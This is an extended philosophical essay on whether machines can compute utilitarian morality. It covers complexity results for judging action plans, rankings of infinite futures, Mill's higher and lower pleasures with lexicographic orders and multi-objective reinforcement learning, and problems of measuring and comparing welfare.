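A machine might leave planning to people and only judge their plans. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) studied how hard it is to judge plans under different moral principles. Their model, like the robot planners described earlier, gives every fact and every act a number for its moral value.

Their utilitarian principle permits a plan if no situation the agent could have reached has a higher total value than the plan's final situation. In their version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever saves five people and kills one, which scores 5 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle permits only pulling the lever.

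They compared this with a simple form of deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong in themselves. This form permits a plan if no act in it has a negative value of its own. A machine can check this by reading through the plan once, so the time needed grows in proportion to the plan's length.

Checking whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. The proof of hardness starts with any planning puzzle, such as whether a robot can rearrange some crates in a crowded warehouse. It adds one act that is always available and brings 1 unit of value, and another that brings 1 more unit but becomes available only when the robot has solved the puzzle. The one-step plan of taking the first unit is then permissible only if the puzzle has no solution, because otherwise the robot could have reached 2 units. A machine that could always judge such a simple plan could therefore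 tell which planning puzzles have solutions.

Lindner and colleagues also tested a principle, based on Asimov's first law of robotics, that rejects a plan if it ends in any harm that another plan would have avoided. Checking a plan against this principle is PSPACE-complete too, even though it never involves adding one person's good to another's, so adding up welfare is not what makes the problem hard. Both principles compare a plan with everything else the agent could have done.

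A rule against causing harm falls between these extremes. In the model, a plan breaks the rule if leaving out some of its acts would have prevented a harm that exists at the end. A machine may have to test every way of leaving acts out, and a plan with 20 acts has more than a million. Checking whether a plan obeys the rule is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is like NP, except that "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. Here, the proof that a plan breaks the rule consists of the harm and the acts whose omission would have prevented it.

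Stenseke and Balkenius contrast these results with a 2005 analysis by Carson Reynolds, who found that evaluating acts takes exponential time in the worst case for both consequentialism and deontology. For utilitarianism, the two findings are compatible, because the known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems also take exponential time in the worst case. They conflict over deontology, probably because the researchers model the deontologist's task differently. Lindner and colleagues start with a number for each act that already indicates whether it is wrong, so most of the moral judgment is made before the computation starts. Working out whether an act breaks a general duty takes much more work. Even in Lindner and colleagues' model, the problem goes from linear time to co-NP-complete when the rule changes from "do none of the acts on this list" to "cause no harm".

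### Futures without an end

In all these problems, the rule for ranking outcomes was clear but hard to apply. If the future might contain infinitely many generations, even stating the rule is hard. When every generation has at least 1 unit of welfare, the total is infinite whatever anyone does, so futures cannot be ranked by their totals.

Economists represent such a future as an endless list of numbers, one for each generation, and look for a ranking of these lists that satisfies two conditions. Under the Pareto condition, a future is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, so (2, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, …). Under equal treatment, swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference, so (2, 1, 1, 1, …) is exactly as good as (1, 2, 1, 1, …). A utilitarian would want both. The ranking should also be consistent and complete, so that it ranks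 any two futures as equal or one above the other.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, but his proof used the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices can be made at once without giving a rule for making them. William Zame showed in 2007 that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. Luc Lauwers reached the same conclusion in 2010 with a different proof, which showed that any such ranking would produce a non-Ramsey set, a mathematical object whose existence depends on the axiom of choice.

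This limit is stricter than undecidability. With an undecidable problem, people can at least state exactly what they are looking for, but here a programmer could not write down the ranking the machine was supposed to follow.

One way out is to accept an incomplete ranking. The overtaking rule compares running totals, and prefers a future if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This treats generations equally and satisfies Pareto, but some pairs have no answer:

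A = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)

B = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)

The running totals of A are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and those of B are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the higher total alternates between A and B with each generation, forever. A machine using this rule could not rank either above the other, or even rank them as equally good.

Discounting future welfare makes the totals finite, as long as welfare stays within fixed limits, so any two outcomes can be compared. However, it treats generations unequally, because later ones count for less. A utilitarian might accept a discount that reflected only a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each generation, since it would not treat anyone's welfare as less important. But if there is any chance that humanity never dies out, the expected total is infinite again.

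A programmer could also limit the machine to futures that eventually settle into a pattern that repeats forever. The machine could first compare the long-run average welfare per generation. If the averages were equal, it could check which future's running total was higher on average. In the example, A is ahead by 1 half the time and behind by 1 the other half, so A and B tie. This ranking is explicit and complete for repeating futures, and it satisfies both conditions. But it doesn't cover futures that never settle into a pattern, and nobody knows whether ours will settle into one.

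### Hard problems in practice

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which may be rare. 3-SAT is a special case of SAT, which allows conditions of any length. The computer scientist Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says that SAT is "solved all the time in practice", especially for verification. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that P and NP could be different even if programs handled the problems people care about perfectly well. Moral problems may still be too hard to solve in practice, but an NP-hardness result alone cannot establish that.

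Many restricted problems are tractable. Suppose a hospital has 100 wards with ten possible acts in each, and acts interact only within a ward. Each ward then has 1,023 possible combinations of one or more acts, so a machine can find the best combination for every ward in 102,300 checks. Searching all 1,000 acts together would require checking more than 10^300 combinations. Restrictions also make prediction easier. If 100 yes-or-no events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a machine can find the probability of the last one in about 400 steps.

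Stenseke warns that such restrictions may not match the world. If two wards need the same surgeon, a machine that plans for each ward separately could solve this simpler problem correctly and still produce a plan that nobody can carry out.

A machine might also settle for a good plan that is not quite the best, and work on the travelling salesman problem shows how well this can turn out. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, which put his within a hundredth of one per cent of the best. It took until May 2004, and computing work equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, to prove that his tour was already the shortest.

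Such a guarantee would be very useful to a hospital or a relief agency, but a small percentage of a large total can still matter. If the best plan for distributing a vaccine would save a million lives, a plan within 0.01 per cent of it could save 100 fewer. Stenseke points out that approximation methods can come with much weaker guarantees, and that someone has to justify morally how close is close enough.

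How close a tractable algorithm can be guaranteed to come to the best outcome depends on the problem. If an agency has a fixed budget and the benefits of its projects add up, choosing the best set of projects is NP-hard, but tractable algorithms can come within any chosen percentage of the best. Other problems allow no such guarantee. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unwatched children may get into mischief. Planning where the babysitters should look is a restless bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that for such problems in general, even deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard, which rules out a tractable method that always comes within a fixed percentage of the best.

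"Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for choosing the first option that meets a set standard. One algorithm in the simulation by Stenseke and Balkenius did this. An act utilitarian can recommend satisficing as a decision procedure when further searching would probably lose more welfare than it gained, even though the chosen act is wrong by the criterion of rightness if a better one was available.

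Switching to another moral theory would not remove these difficulties. A machine can follow the rule "in situation X, do Y" with a single lookup, but only after it recognises that it is in situation X. Some formal logics for reasoning about what agents ought to do are undecidable. Virtue ethics, which puts character first, would require a machine to learn good conduct from examples. The No Free Lunch theorems in Stenseke's survey show that, averaged over every possible pattern in the data, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, so a learner can succeed only if its assumptions fit the world. The only theory in these comparisons that clearly requires little computation is a list of forbidden acts, which someone other than the machine has to write.

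### Whether a perfect moral machine is impossible

Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He is right if a perfect machine must find the exact best plan in every possible situation. The undecidability of endless planning alone proves the impossibility for a utilitarian machine, whether or not P equals NP.

The conclusion does not follow if a perfect machine only has to choose correctly in every situation it actually meets. A machine will meet a finite number of situations before it wears out. If each has a best act, then in the mathematical sense there exists a finite table that pairs every situation with its best act, and a machine with that table would always choose correctly. Complexity theory gives reasons to think that nobody could produce or verify the table, but no reason to think that the machine must make a mistake. So nobody can guarantee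 that a machine will act perfectly, just as people cannot guarantee it of themselves.

Perfection could also mean making the best use of limited resources, which is what Stenseke advises developers to aim for. Every physical machine has a finite memory, and he cites work by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues showing that some endless planning problems become decidable when the plan can use only finite memory. So the best that a particular machine can do may be computable even when the best possible plan is not.

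He also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis. In one version, a moral theory meant to guide an agent should set only problems that the agent can solve with the resources it has. An act utilitarian can accept this as a condition on decision procedures, but it looks mistaken as a condition on the criterion of rightness, because the time needed to find the best plan does not affect which plan is best.

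The thesis is more persuasive about blame. If a hospital's planning program misses a better schedule that no feasible search would have found, neither the program's designers nor the staff who relied on it are to blame. But if there were only 15 combinations and the program missed the best one, someone should have checked them all.

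## Whether the quantity of pleasure can be an objective criterion

In the results about computing time, an oracle or a programmer supplied the value of each outcome. Bentham wanted to work that value out from the quantity of pleasure. Here is an argument that this would not give an algorithm what it needs:

1. An algorithm for finding the best act needs an objective criterion of value, which everyone who uses it will apply alike.
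2. If pleasure is the only good, the obvious criterion is its quantity, meaning how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people feel it.
3. Equal quantities of pleasure can differ in worth.
4. So ranking outcomes by quantity alone will put some of them in the wrong order.
5. The remaining difference is one of quality, which people can settle only by consulting the preferences of experienced judges, not by measuring anything.
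6. Therefore no algorithm can rank outcomes correctly by the pleasure they contain.

### What "objective" means

A criterion can be objective in at least three senses. It may concern facts that hold whatever anyone thinks about them, such as the weight of a parcel. People may agree on it, as chess players agree on what counts as checkmate. Or everyone who applies it to the same case may get the same result, as when two postal clerks use the same price table and charge the same for a parcel, even if customers think the prices are unfair.

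An algorithm only requires that its criterion be applied uniformly. JEREMY met this requirement because the same answers from a user always produced the same total, even though nobody had shown that "very pleasurable" should count as 2. A program can apply a mistaken criterion with perfect consistency, so a utilitarian has reason to look for the right one, but the program can run without it.

Pleasures exist only in minds, so no criterion based on pleasure could hold in a world without minds. But how much pain Ann feels may be a fact that does not depend on what her nurse believes or what Ann remembers a week later.

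### Push-pin and poetry

Bentham denied that equal quantities of pleasure can differ in worth. In *The Rationale of Reward*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that, "prejudice apart", push-pin, a simple children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry. He thought that if it gives more pleasure than either, it is more valuable. He added that everybody can play push-pin while only a few people enjoy poetry, and that push-pin is always innocent, which he would not say of poetry.

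Mill later quoted Bentham from memory as saying that "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". This is milder than the original, since Bentham seems to have thought that push-pin gave more pleasure than poetry.

Whether Bentham was right depends partly on what "intensity" means. Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, distinguishes two conceptions. On the first, the intensity of a pleasure is a psychological feature, like the intensity of a colour, which a person can notice without deciding how good the pleasure is. On the second, intensity depends on how the person values the pleasure, so if someone values a one-minute pleasure and a two-minute pleasure equally, the shorter one must be twice as intense. Crisp thinks Bentham probably did not separate the two.

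If intensity depends on valuation, equal quantities of pleasure are equally valuable to the person by definition, so nobody can use the quantity of a pleasure to find out its worth. If intensity is a psychological feature, quantity is independent of valuation, but it is an open question whether worth always matches quantity.

Mill thought the value of a pleasure did not depend on its quantity alone. Critics had called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for pigs, and earlier utilitarians had answered that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill accepted this answer but thought utilitarians could take "higher ground". He wrote that it would be absurd to judge everything else by both quality and quantity but pleasures by quantity alone. This analogy is weak because a Benthamite can say that the quality of wine or cloth matters because better wine and cloth give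 more pleasure, which does not show that pleasures themselves differ in quality.

### The competent judges

In his more important argument, Mill compares two pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other they are capable of enjoying, even knowing that the preferred pleasure brings more discontent, it is superior in quality, and quantity matters little by comparison.

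These claims differ greatly in strength, and Crisp notes that Mill does not separate them. A judge who thinks an hour of poetry is worth three hours of push-pin believes that quality matters. Ranking the two by unadjusted quantity would be wrong, but a programmer could correct the ranking by multiplying the hours of poetry by three. Only a judge who would not trade the poetry for any amount of push-pin is a problem for a single scale.

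"Higher" and "lower" are also relative terms. Crisp would prefer the taste of a particular café's cappuccino to any amount of pleasure from scratching an itch, but he would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. So the cappuccino is a higher pleasure when compared with scratching and a lower one when compared with philosophy. A program would have to store a level for each pleasure, and these three already need three levels.

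Someone also has to decide who is competent to judge. Crisp argues that a judge must have enjoyed both pleasures in the right way. For example, a person who likes reading Hegel only because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer cannot assess the pleasure of philosophy. The philosopher Alan Ryan doubted that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can assess a debauched life, any more than a sensualist leafing through Hume can assess philosophy. Crisp replies that many of the philosophers he knows enjoy physical pleasures well enough. This is a good reply, but someone still has to decide which philosophers those are.

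Mill makes it harder to select competent judges. He admits that many people who love everything noble in their youth later sink into indolence and selfishness, but believes they lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they settled for lower ones. A defender of Mill could then disqualify anybody who tried both kinds and preferred the lower, so no verdict would count against the higher pleasures. Avoiding this requires a test of competence that doesn't depend on which kind a person prefers, such as whether they can still follow a difficult poem.

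Mill's best reply to the complaint that preferences are not measurements is that quantity also has to be judged. Only people who have felt two pains can tell us which is more acute, so there is "no other tribunal to be referred to even on the question of quantity". If he is right, Bentham also needs judges to compare intensities, so the argument's contrast between measured quantity and judged quality fails there, although we can still time a pleasure and count the people who feel it.

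### Majorities that run in a circle

When competent judges differ, Mill treats the verdict of the majority as final. Suppose three judges rank three pleasures like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Opera | Chess | Swimming |
| Judge 2 | Chess | Swimming | Opera |
| Judge 3 | Swimming | Opera | Chess |

Judge 1 prefers opera to chess and chess to swimming. Judge 2 prefers chess to swimming and swimming to opera. Judge 3 prefers swimming to opera and opera to chess. Each judge is consistent, but the majority prefers opera to chess, chess to swimming and swimming to opera. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

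A program that followed Mill's rule would still produce an answer, but the answer would depend on the order of the comparisons. If it compared opera with chess and then the winner with swimming, swimming would win. If it started with chess and swimming, opera would win, and if it started with swimming and opera, chess would win. A programmer could fix the order in advance so that everyone who ran the program got the same result, but nothing about the pleasures would justify that order.

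Mill's standard of "all or almost all" judges is less likely to produce a circle than a bare majority is. Any consistent judge must disagree with at least one of the three steps in the circle, so the three majorities cannot all be larger than two thirds. If "almost all" means at least nine judges in ten, a circle would have to include at least ten pleasures. However, this standard would leave many pairs of pleasures unranked.

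The significance of a circle in the majority verdicts depends on whether the judges discover the worth of a pleasure or create it. Crisp thinks they discover it. On his reading, a judge calls a pain intense because it is intense, and Mill treats judgements of quality in the same way. The verdicts are therefore evidence and can be mistaken, so a circle shows that at least one of the majorities is wrong. Crisp adds that the majority is more likely to be right than the minority, but this holds only if the judges are reasonably reliable. With three independent judges, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time if each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but only about 35 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance.

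The philosopher T. H. Green also thought that Mill's judges respond to a value that is already there. Mill explains their preferences by a "sense of dignity", and Green argued that people would not choose an activity they often find less pleasant unless they already thought it more valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates argues that the gods love what is pious because it is pious. If Green is right, the worth of a pleasure is objective in that it does not depend on anyone's opinion, even though people have to consult opinions to find it. If the preferences create the worth, a circle in them means there is no correct ranking for a program to find.

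### The dilemma about quality

Green's reading makes it doubtful that Mill still believed pleasure was the only good. Henry Sidgwick, F. H. Bradley and G. E. Moore all pressed a version of this objection, which Crisp sets out as a dilemma. If only pleasantness makes an experience valuable, a higher pleasure must be better because it is more pleasant. Enough of a lower pleasure should then outweigh it, and the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity. If something else, such as nobility, makes the higher pleasure better, then pleasure is not the only good, and Mill has given up hedonism.

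Crisp thinks this begs the question against Mill by assuming that pleasantness works like weight. On Crisp's reading of Mill, how pleasant an experience is depends on its intensity, its duration and its nature. A noble pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, and its nobility helps to make it so. Nobility is therefore no more a separate good than duration is. If a critic asks why the nature of an experience should affect its pleasantness, Mill can say that it just does, since Bentham has no further explanation of why intensity and duration matter either.

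This makes Mill consistent, but Crisp himself finds a gap in it. If nobility can add to an experience's value by making it more enjoyable, it is hard to see why nobility could never add value by itself. Mill also needs an account of pleasantness that differs from Bentham's, but does not supply one.

Another defence gives up hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that by "pleasures" Mill often means activities such as music or the exercise of virtue, rather than the feelings they cause. On this view, happiness consists mainly in using our higher capacities, and Mill's only fault was describing it misleadingly. This reading fits his remark that judges prefer a "manner of existence", but less well his statement that happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain.

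The dilemma matters more for interpreting Mill than for computation. A utilitarian can count nobility or knowledge as part of welfare and still try to maximize welfare. The program would need another input, and someone would have to say how much nobility is worth.

### Arithmetic in Mill's fifth chapter

In a footnote to chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill sounds much more like Bentham. Herbert Spencer had argued that the principle of utility presupposes that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that it supposes only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whether the same person or different people feel them. He wrote that if the principle rests on any earlier one, it is that "the truths of arithmetic are applicable to the valuation of happiness", as they are to all other measurable quantities.

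This is hard to reconcile with his statement in chapter 2 that neither pains nor pleasures are homogeneous. If no amount of push-pin can equal an hour of poetry, adding the two pleasures together seems as pointless as adding a length to a temperature.

The two passages are compatible if we keep separate totals for higher and lower pleasure, though Mill does not propose this himself. If one person enjoys 2 units of higher pleasure and 5 of lower, and another enjoys 1 and 7, together they have 3 units of higher pleasure and 12 of lower. Each unit counts the same whoever feels it, so we can add up each kind of pleasure and compare two outcomes by comparing their pairs of totals. Keeping totals also rules out settling the ranking by bare majorities. If one total is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first must be larger than the third, whereas majority rankings can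 form a circle, as the judges' example shows.

### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp tests the strongest version of Mill's view with a thought experiment in which an angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice of two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success, travel and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

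If pleasures add up as Bentham assumed, the soul should accept some version of this offer. Suppose each year of Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure and each year of the oyster's contains 0.01. Haydn's total is 77,000, and the oyster passes it after 7.7 million years. The oyster wouldn't get bored, because Crisp stipulates that it enjoys its ten millionth bask as much as its first. Many people would still choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster lived. Mill can agree with them, because he thinks no amount of some pleasures can outweigh others.

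The philosopher Derek Parfit had a similar reaction to a human case. He thought a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternal life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes, even though every day of that eternal life would be worth living.

These reactions are some evidence for Mill, but we have two reasons to discount them. Nobody can imagine 7.7 million years, so people may be picturing a much shorter oyster's life when they compare it with Haydn's. They may also dislike the thought of ceasing to be human, which is not a judgement about pleasure.

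One can also prefer Haydn and still measure value on a single numerical scale. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, point out that the value of a pleasure need not grow in proportion to its quantity. If each extra year of the oyster's life adds 0.1 per cent less value than the year before, its total value never exceeds 10 units, however much pleasure it contains, and Haydn's life is worth far more. But this conflicts with Mill's footnote, because the ten millionth year would be less desirable than the first despite containing as much happiness.

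### The argument from small steps

The most serious objection to absolute priority starts with a long series of pleasures, each only slightly less fine than the one before. The first is Haydn's pleasure in conducting his own symphony, and the last is the oyster's pleasure in basking. Enough of any pleasure in the series seems to outweigh the slightly finer one before it. If two hours of each pleasure always outweigh one hour of the pleasure before it, then after 100 steps, 2¹⁰⁰ hours of the oyster's pleasure outweigh an hour of Haydn's. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of Mill seems to have to say that, somewhere in the series, no amount of one pleasure can outweigh the nearly identical pleasure before it.

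Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examine this with two definitions. A good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if a large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They show that the first good in a series can be strongly superior to the last even if no good in the series is strongly superior to the next.

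Their example has three goods. A single unit of the first is worth 5, of the second 3 and of the third 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before. Any number of units of the third good is worth less than 4 (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so one unit of the first is better than any amount of the third. But three units of the second good are worth 5.25, more than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit of the second.

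The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to defend the view that some suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering. It argues that the conclusion of the small-steps argument does not follow, even if a large enough amount of each bad is worse than the slightly greater bad before it.

This reply has limits, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove that if the first good in a series is even weakly superior to the last, some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next. Their proof assumes only that the ranking is complete and consistent. In their example, two units of the first good are worth 7.5, while no number of units of the second is worth more than 6.

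The reply is also unavailable to anyone who simply adds up value. Addition satisfies weak independence, the condition that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that weak and strong superiority are equivalent under this condition. Suppose some number of hours of push-pin, say 50, is at least as good as one hour of poetry. We can then replace ten hours of poetry, one at a time, with 50 hours of push-pin each, so 500 hours of push-pin must be at least as good as all ten. The same reasoning applies to any number of hours of poetry, so if one hour is not better than every amount of push-pin, no larger number of hours is either.

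A utilitarian who adds up pleasures and prefers Haydn's life to any oyster's must therefore accept that, somewhere in the series, the smallest amount of one pleasure is better than any amount of the next. This is very hard to believe if the pleasures differ only in intensity. It is easier to believe if they differ in kind, for instance if one involves understanding a piece of music and the next does not, though understanding also comes in degrees.

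Crisp accepts that there are discontinuities, but thinks that giving higher pleasures priority in every choice is too extreme. Someone who did so would read philosophy for as long as they could enjoy it properly, and have a gin and tonic only when too tired to go on. He also thinks that someone who had read everything else by Jane Austen could quite rationally skip *Northanger Abbey* in return for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. He finds Mill's view more plausible as a claim about whole lives, such as Haydn's and the oyster's. That would give a program a rule for ranking lives, but not for deciding what someone should do at a particular time.

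### Programming a strict priority

Even if a strict priority for higher pleasures is a bad theory of welfare, it is easy to program. A program can give each outcome one score for higher pleasures and another for lower pleasures, then rank outcomes by the first score and use the second only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words letter by letter in the same way.

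| Act | Higher pleasure | Lower pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 900,000 |

Act C loses because it scores below A and B on higher pleasure, despite its very large score for lower pleasure. A and B tie on higher pleasure, so B wins on lower pleasure, by 12 to 10. A program that recognised more levels of pleasure would only need more columns.

This kind of priority also works with probabilities. Ordinary expected-utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Without continuity, an agent whose preferences satisfy the theory's other assumptions can still maximise expected utility,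 but its utilities may be lists of numbers that it compares lexicographically.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of choices. Their concern is safety, but the comparison has the same form. In their example, an agent moves through a small network of states, and leaving some of them carries a 10 per cent risk of an unsafe outcome. From one state, the agent goes left because that route is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward.

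Giving higher pleasures strict priority has extreme consequences when outcomes are uncertain, because even the slightest increase in the chance of a higher pleasure outweighs any amount of lower pleasure. A program that followed Mill's strongest claim literally would take a meal away from everyone in a city to raise one person's chance of appreciating a sonnet by one in a billion, unless going hungry would deprive somebody else of a higher pleasure.

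If the program learns its scores from experience, two acts that are really equal will almost never have exactly equal estimates, so the lower pleasures, which only break ties, would hardly ever count. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) handles this with a tolerance. Its program first keeps every act whose score on the most important scale is close enough to the best, then compares those acts on the next scale.

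They proved that their method eventually learns the right policy under certain conditions. The agent must keep trying every act in every situation, and the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest real difference between two acts. Programmers generally cannot know that difference in advance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) are more cautious in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees and report practical failures, such as agents that never reach their goal.

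A tolerance that is too large can make choices inconsistent, because removing an act the program would not have chosen can change which act it chooses. Suppose the tolerance is 0.6, and three acts score (10, 0), (9.5, 1) and (9, 2). The best first score is 10, so the program keeps the first two acts and chooses (9.5, 1) for its higher second score. If (10, 0) becomes unavailable, the best first score is 9.5, so the program keeps both remaining acts and chooses (9, 2).

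### When one number is enough

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no single scale of real numbers can represent a lexicographic order if both scores can be any real number. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. Suppose there were such a scale, *u*. For every higher score *a*, the outcome (*a*, 2) is better than (*a*, 1), so there is a gap on the scale between *u*(*a*, 1) and *u*(*a*, 2). Gaps for different values of *a* cannot overlap, because every outcome with a larger *a* ranks above every outcome with a smaller one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be a separate fraction for every *a*.

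The proof depends on the continuum of possible scores. Dean also proves that any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list, or of an infinite list that is countable like the whole numbers, has a numerical scale. For a finite list, the scale can be each outcome's place in the ranking. In the table of acts A, B and C, where the scores are whole numbers and every lower score is below a million, we can also multiply the higher score by 1,000,000 and add the lower score. This gives A 3,000,010, B 3,000,012 and C 2,900,000, which ranks the acts correctly.

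That formula fails once outcomes are weighted by probability, because a one-in-ten-million chance of an extra unit of higher pleasure would add only 0.1 to the total, less than one unit of lower pleasure. But a computer stores probabilities to a limited number of decimal places. If it uses nine, multiplying the higher score by 10¹⁵ restores the strict priority of higher pleasure.

On a real continuum, a program would also have trouble with the two-part comparison. If it could read exact scores only one digit at a time, it could never confirm a tie, because the next digit might always differ. Rounding removes this problem and makes the list of possible scores finite, so a single scale exists again.

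Even on a continuum, whether one number is enough depends on which numbers we allow. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) uses a number system that includes infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is one of them, an outcome with a score of *r* on the higher level and *s* on the lower gets the single value *r* + ε*s*. No real difference in *s* can make up for a real difference in *r*. A computer would store such a number as the pair (*r*, *s*) and compare two of them by *r* first, using *s* only to break ties.

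## Units of welfare and comparisons between people

Even if Bentham was right that pleasures differ only in amount, somebody has to measure the amounts before a program can add them up. Measuring them requires a unit, and that unit must mean the same for Ann and Bob if the program is to add their welfare together.

### The hedonimeter

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that continuously records how much pleasure a person feels. It draws a curve over time, and the area between the curve and the zero line is the person's happiness for that period. Someone who feels a steady 3 units of pleasure for two hours and then 1 unit for four hours has 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 unit-hours of happiness. The happiness of a population is the sum of everyone's areas.

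Edgeworth's unit was the just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He argued that all such increments are equal. A person could prefer one to another only if it contained more pleasure, and then it would consist of at least two increments. Edgeworth did not regard this as a proof, but compared it to the principle of indifference about probabilities, which people agree to act on although it is hard to justify.

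Edgeworth then extended the rule to everyone, so that an increment has the same value whoever feels it. He was answering the economist William Stanley Jevons, who accepted that people could measure their own pleasures but denied that anyone could compare the pleasures of different people. Edgeworth thought both tasks involved the same kinds of difficulty. For example, thoughts and feelings may run faster in some states of mind than in others. If one state is 3 increments above zero, another is 2, and the first runs twice as fast, Edgeworth would score them 6 and 2 over the same length of time. This speed may differ between people, but it also changes within one person from hour to hour.

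The unit causes problems when some people notice finer differences than others. Suppose Ann can distinguish 40 levels between misery and bliss, and Bob only 20. By Edgeworth's rule, taking Ann from misery to bliss is worth twice as much as doing the same for Bob. Perhaps she feels twice as much, or perhaps she is just better at telling her feelings apart, and we can't tell which by counting the levels. Edgeworth believed that people differ in their capacity for happiness, and used this to defend the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. His unit still has supporters. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, for example, uses it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparing welfare between people.

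### Comparing remembered pleasures

Without a hedonimeter, people have to compare pleasures by reflection. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick found that he could do this only roughly. Over a good dinner, he could sometimes tell which dish gave him more pleasure, but very often he couldn't. He was even less confident about comparing pleasures of different kinds, such as work and rest. He pointed out that people can seldom feel two pleasures at the same time, so they usually have to imagine at least one of them.

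One person's judgements of the same past experiences also change with mood and with what is easy to recall. Sidgwick found it much easier to imagine the uneasy wait before seasickness than the nausea itself, although he knew he had judged the nausea far worse at the time. Averaging several estimates made in different moods would help, but he expected only a rough approximation, since people may never be in a perfectly neutral mood. He added that nobody can verify that each pleasure has a definite degree. Even so, he admitted that he went on comparing pleasures and relying on the results.

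Later experiments on memory support his doubts. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman published a study of 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful. Patients rated their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10, and afterwards judged the total pain. These judgements closely matched the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly bad, although they contained more minutes of pain.

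Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested the effect of the ending in a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum briefly before removing it, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the final moments at 1.7 out of 10 on average, against 2.5 for the others. They also rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9, even though the doctors had only added discomfort.

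The two measures can lead to different decisions. Suppose a patient rates the pain in each minute of a four-minute procedure as 2, 5, 8 and 7, for a total of 22. Adding three minutes at 2 raises the total to 28. But the average of the worst moment and the last one falls from 7.5 to 5, so the patient remembers the longer procedure as less painful. A program that minimizes total pain would recommend stopping after four minutes, while one that minimizes remembered pain would recommend the extra three.

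People also choose by what they remember. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an earlier experiment with two trials. In one, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one.

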